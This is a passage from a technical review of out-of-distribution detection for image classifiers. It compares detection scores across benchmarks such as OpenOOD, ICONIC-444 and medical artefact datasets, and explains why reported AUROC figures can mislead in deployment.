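| Energy | 0.876, 0.912 | 0.809, 0.798 | 0.759, 0.895 |
| ViM | 0.887, 0.935 | 0.750, 0.817 | 0.721, 0.927 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842, 0.897 | 0.587, 0.694 | 0.554, 0.743 |

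Far data are usually easier to detect, but with CIFAR-100 both logit-based scores did slightly worse on far data than on near data. Outlier exposure had a larger gap there, scoring 0.883 on near data and 0.814 on far data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to training outliers that resembled one of the near datasets.

The gap between near and far shifts persists in newer work. A CLIP-based method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) separates CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.842, and from handwritten digits with an AUROC of almost exactly 1. With ImageNet as the ID data, its AUROC is 0.842 on the near dataset NINCO and 0.967 on textures.

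A more recent benchmark, *ICONIC-444*, tests a wider range of shifts. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed 3.1 million objects falling through an industrial sorting machine and trained networks to classify almonds, wheat, kernels or a wide range of foods. Near-OOD images show other foods, far-OOD images show non-food objects such as glass and stones, and extreme-OOD images are ordinary photographs from collections such as ImageNet.

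| Score | Near | Far | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.881 | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| ViM | 0.855 | 0.936 | 0.971 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.963 |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.799 | 0.859 | 0.810 |
| Energy | 0.776 | 0.847 | 0.693 |

GRAM compares the correlations between an image's features in several layers with those of the training images. GRAM and the other scores that use features improve at every step, but the two that use only logits get worse at the last step, where the images look least like the training data.

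### Large shifts that detectors miss

*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.165 when an ImageNet classifier's energy score was used to detect handwritten digits. The score therefore ranked a digit as more familiar than an ImageNet photograph in over four fifths of comparisons. With the same network, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.998.

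Feature-based methods can also miss obvious differences. In the almond task of ICONIC-444, GRAM had the lowest average error rates of the 22 methods tested, but its FPR@95 was still 90.6% for wood pellets and 57.6% for cigarette butts. The rate was lower for glass shards (31.6%), even though they resemble pieces of almond shell.

A shift affects detection only if it changes the score. Suppose a network has two independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the OOD score is the first feature. A shift of ten standard deviations in the second feature alone gives an AUROC of 0.5, while a shift of one standard deviation in the first gives 0.76.

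Which differences change the score depends on how the network was trained, even when its architecture stays the same. Both OpenOOD v1.5 and Krumpl and colleagues' later study used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and they share the same near and far test sets. But the later study used a newer set of trained weights:

| Score | Near, OpenOOD v1.5 | Near, newer weights | Far, OpenOOD v1.5 | Far, newer weights |
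|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.544 | 0.895 | 0.514 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.554 | 0.765 | 0.743 | 0.937 |

The energy score did better in one study and the Mahalanobis score in the other. The most likely reason is that the studies used different weights, though they may also have computed the scores differently.

### Rankings that do not last

Zhang and colleagues found that no method performed best on every dataset. On near-OOD data, the nearest-neighbour method had an AUROC of 0.906 for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.880 for the softmax baseline, but 0.711 for ImageNet-1K, compared with 0.760. ASH, which alters a network's features before computing the score, reached only 0.753 on CIFAR-10 but was the best of the methods that need no retraining on ImageNet-1K (0.782).

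Larger differences appear between fields. Krumpl and colleagues tested a combination of Mahalanobis scores from several layers, weighted using OOD examples. The combination averaged 0.984 on three medical tasks but only 0.544 on ImageNet. The best layer weights also changed with the OOD dataset used for tuning, even within ImageNet's near-OOD group.

Retraining the same network can also change the ranking. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds and compared seven OOD scores. The network's accuracy barely changed (mean 92.7%, standard deviation 0.3 points). But when the OOD data were house numbers, the AUPR of the nearest-neighbour score varied by 44.5 points, and its rank varied between second and last.

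Changing the split between training and test data, or the way training images were altered, also changed how the methods ranked. Drawing a different random sample of OOD images barely changed the ranking, so a larger OOD test set would not have made it stable.

The instability was much smaller when the OOD images came from CIFAR-100, and the energy score had the highest AUPR with every seed. Not every network varies so much on far data, either. Over three training runs in OpenOOD v1.5, the AUROC of nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10's far datasets had a standard deviation of only 0.001, though averaging over the four datasets hides some variation. Even so, a small lead from a single training run is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

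### Faults in the test sets

Many test images labeled OOD contain objects from the ID classes. Krumpl and colleagues describe two kinds of contamination in their ICONIC-444 paper. Sometimes the categories overlap, as when an OOD set includes hayfields and ImageNet has a class for hay. In other cases an ID object appears by accident, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky.

Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein built NINCO in 2023 as a cleaner test for ImageNet classifiers, with 5,879 images in 64 classes. Some of its images are still ambiguous. When Krumpl and colleagues inspected the OOD images that their detector accepted most confidently, they found waffles matched to ImageNet's waffle irons, and a clam photographed with a snorkel in the background. SSB-hard, the other near-OOD set for ImageNet, had clearer overlaps, such as a "cruise liner" that fits ImageNet's ocean liner class.

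Contamination limits the score of even a perfect detector. If 20% of the OOD test images show ID classes and score like ordinary ID images, a detector that ranks every unfamiliar object above every familiar one gets an AUROC of only 0.90 and an FPR@95 of 19%. A detector that only identified which dataset each image came from could reach an AUROC of 1.

OpenOOD v1.5 tests how strongly detectors respond to such differences in style. It adds damaged, restyled and newly collected pictures of ImageNet's classes to the ID images and leaves the OOD images unchanged. The AUROC of the softmax baseline drops from 0.760 to 0.608 on near-OOD data and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far-OOD data. Most of the other detectors also lose more than 0.10 on near-OOD data. *OpenEarthSensing* (2025) reports a similar problem with satellite images, where detectors often mistake covariate shifts for new classes.

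Zhang and colleagues consider this a fault, since they count such images as ID. But the classifier's accuracy is only 54% on the enlarged ID set, compared with 76% on the original. The classifier may therefore get many of the flagged restyled images wrong, and those flags might be useful to an operator.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong answers are different tasks. Jaeger and colleagues' classifier of apes and bears shows how they can come apart:

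| | The classifier is right | The classifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **ID input** | A clear photograph of a familiar breed of ape, labelled "ape" | A familiar ape half hidden by leaves, labelled "bear" |
| **OOD input** | An unfamiliar breed of ape, labelled "ape" | A meerkat or a house number, labelled "bear" |

An OOD detector should flag the bottom row, and an error detector should flag the right-hand column. The usual OOD benchmarks penalise a detector for flagging the image of the half-hidden ape, even though the classifier misclassifies it.

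In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin and colleagues study runtime monitors, which check a network's predictions during use and try to stop the unsafe ones. They argue for judging monitors by the wrong predictions they discard rather than by how well they detect OOD inputs. Their experiments show that good OOD detection results can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors on OOD detection does not identify the best one for catching errors.

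A more robust classifier can make OOD detection look worse. Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with CLIP's version on pictures of ImageNet's objects in other styles. CLIP's network labelled 61% of the pictures correctly, compared with 36% for the ordinary one. With the softmax baseline as the detector, it also accepted more of them, 92% compared with 72%. Counting every accepted picture as a detection failure would therefore favour the ordinary network, although it makes more mistakes. But even if both systems rejected only pictures they had mislabelled, they would still accept wrong answers on about a third of all the pictures.

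Averly and Chao therefore propose that a detector should flag any image its classifier gets wrong, even an in-distribution (ID) one. By this standard, the softmax baseline was the best of five scores at catching errors on ID images and generally the best on restyled images. No score was consistently best on images from new classes.

Jaeger and colleagues reached a similar result in a larger comparison, which included tissue slides and wildlife photographs as well as damaged images and new classes. The softmax baseline did best overall, ahead of methods such as dropout and the Mahalanobis distance.

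They measured performance by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. AURC is the average of the error rates among the most confident answer, the two most confident, the three most confident and so on. If a classifier gives four answers and only the third most confident is wrong, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC is 0.146. If only the least confident answer were wrong, the AURC would be 0.063.

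An AUROC for separating right from wrong answers does not measure how many errors the classifier makes. A training method could raise that AUROC by adding errors that are easy to spot, while the AURC also counts the extra errors. For tests on new classes, Jaeger and colleagues leave out the ID images that the classifier gets wrong, so flagging them does not affect a detector's score.

### Rulers and annotations in medical images

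Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) compared both tasks on medical images in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*. They trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions without rulers, and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations. The OOD images were 250 skin photographs with rulers and 228 ultrasound images with annotations. These are covariate shifts, since the diagnoses are the same as in training.

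To test how the artefacts affected the classifier, the researchers copied each OOD image and covered the ruler or annotation with pixels from elsewhere in the image. Some artefacts changed the diagnosis, and some made the classifier as confident as it was on ID images. This may be because an artefact can resemble a pattern that the network associates with a disease. A detector that flags only low-confidence images will miss these high-confidence cases.

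They tested 16 scores with two network designs. These AUROCs are for ResNet-18:

| Score | Rulers: OOD against ID | Rulers: wrong against right | Annotations: OOD against ID | Annotations: wrong against right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Softmax probability, ensemble | 0.499 | 0.642 | 0.560 | 0.664 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |
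| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.807 | 0.617 | 0.774 | 0.539 |

The feature scores were much better at finding the artefacts, but on the ultrasound images they barely separated right diagnoses from wrong ones. On the skin images, they were only slightly worse than the other scores at this. No score was good at detecting errors, and the highest AUROC for that task in the study was 0.709. The feature scores' advantage in OOD detection is also partly due to prior knowledge, since the researchers took the Mahalanobis features from early layers, where previous work had found such artefacts easiest to detect.

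Anthony and Kamnitsas then discarded the images that each detector flagged. Discarding those flagged by the softmax score made the remaining diagnoses more accurate but hardly reduced the share of images with artefacts. Among the OOD images that remained, a larger share of diagnoses was correct only because of the artefact.

A monitor judged only by the errors it catches can look successful when it accepts test images in which rulers happen to lead the network to the right diagnosis. At a clinic that uses rulers differently, the same network could give wrong diagnoses with the same confidence.

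The Mahalanobis score removed more of the images with artefacts, but the diagnoses for the remaining images could be less accurate than before. Applying both detectors in turn gave the most trustworthy diagnoses but discarded more images. The two scores can complement each other because they respond to different things. A hospital would still need enough doctors to examine all the rejected images.

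### From a reported AUROC to a new deployment

A reported AUROC measures how well one score, computed from one trained network, separates two particular sets of images. Even for those images, it does not determine how many OOD inputs will pass as in-distribution at a useful threshold.

Let $h$ be the FPR@95. An accepted OOD input can score higher than at most 95% of ID inputs, so

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1-0.05\,h, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad h \le \frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{0.05}.$$

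If a detector's threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, an AUROC of 0.99 guarantees that no more than 20% of OOD inputs pass. With an AUROC of 0.95, every OOD input could pass by scoring just below the threshold.

Real detectors are usually far from this worst case, but a detector with a high AUROC can still accept many OOD inputs. On the far-OOD objects of ICONIC-444, a nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.925 but accepted 34% of the objects at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of ID images. Krumpl and colleagues argue that a food factory can't afford to reject 5% of its good products. At a threshold that accepts 99% of ID images, the same detector accepted 58% of the far-OOD objects.

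An average over several test sets can hide poor performance on the kind of input that matters most. In Krumpl and colleagues' later study, ViM's AUROC averaged 0.855 over seven OOD datasets for ImageNet, but it was 0.998 on handwritten digits and 0.579 on SSB-hard. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well ViM would detect an unfamiliar animal.

To apply a published figure to a new deployment, an operator has to assume that the network and detection score are the same, that ordinary inputs there score like the ID test images, and that unfamiliar inputs score like the OOD test images. The operator can check the second assumption by running the detector on recent inputs known to be ordinary and counting the false alarms. The third is harder to check because it concerns inputs that may not have occurred yet. Tests on several plausible kinds of OOD input can reveal weaknesses, but they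 can't establish a detection rate for kinds that weren't tested.

Even if all three assumptions hold, the AUROC for OOD detection does not measure how often the accepted answers are right. Estimating that without further assumptions requires correct labels for a sample of the inputs accepted in deployment.
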